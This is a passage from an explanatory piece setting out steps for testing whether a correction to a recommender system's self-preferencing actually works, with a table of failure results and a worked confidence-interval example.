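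2. **Measure for at least four weeks before the change.** Record the promoted category's position-weighted share in every part of the app, including advertisements. A shop could otherwise demote its own products in search and make up for it in paid slots. Record clicks per showing, the spread between users and a short survey as well.
3. **Give the correction to a random group.** Compare it with an equally large group that keeps the old system, and train a separate model for each. Change one thing at a time.
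4. **Measure every week for at least three months.** Continue until the corrected model no longer trains on uncorrected data. If the model uses the past twelve months of data, that means either waiting a year or cleaning the old records.
5. **Run a small test boost.** Take 200 established items with similar records, boost a random half for a week, then stop. After the model retrains, compare the two halves among people who never saw the boost.
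6. **Have someone else repeat the analysis.** An outside reviewer should work from the raw logs, or from data obtained under the DSA's access rules. Test accounts and volunteers' feeds can provide a check on the logs.

Each remedy can fail in its own way.

| Remedy | Result that would show it failed |
|---|---|
| Exposure correction | The test items that had the boost still get more exposure than the others after retraining |
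| New weights, new label or a cap | The promoted category's total exposure stays above the limit set in advance |
| A choice of ranking | Changing the setting barely changes the feed, or the setting does not last |
| Any of them | Users are worse off than the comparison group on the chosen measure of welfare |

The last row needs its own result, because a correction can remove a shift and still make the service worse. If Google's warning is accurate, its remedy could curb self-preferencing but leave searchers with worse results. If people's tastes have also changed, the reviewer has to decide which changes need correcting. The "safe" shifts proposed by Carroll and colleagues are only a starting point for that decision.

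A small test can also make a failed correction look successful. Suppose a boost had raised a category's share by 10 percentage points, and the operator agreed in advance that no more than 2 points should remain. After three months, the estimated remaining effect is 1 point. If the 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 1.8, the correction has worked. If it runs from −3 to 5, the result is inconclusive and the test needs more users. If the estimate is instead 6 points, with an interval from 4 to 8, the correction has failed, and the operator should check whether the boost has returned at another entry point before adjusting the weights again.
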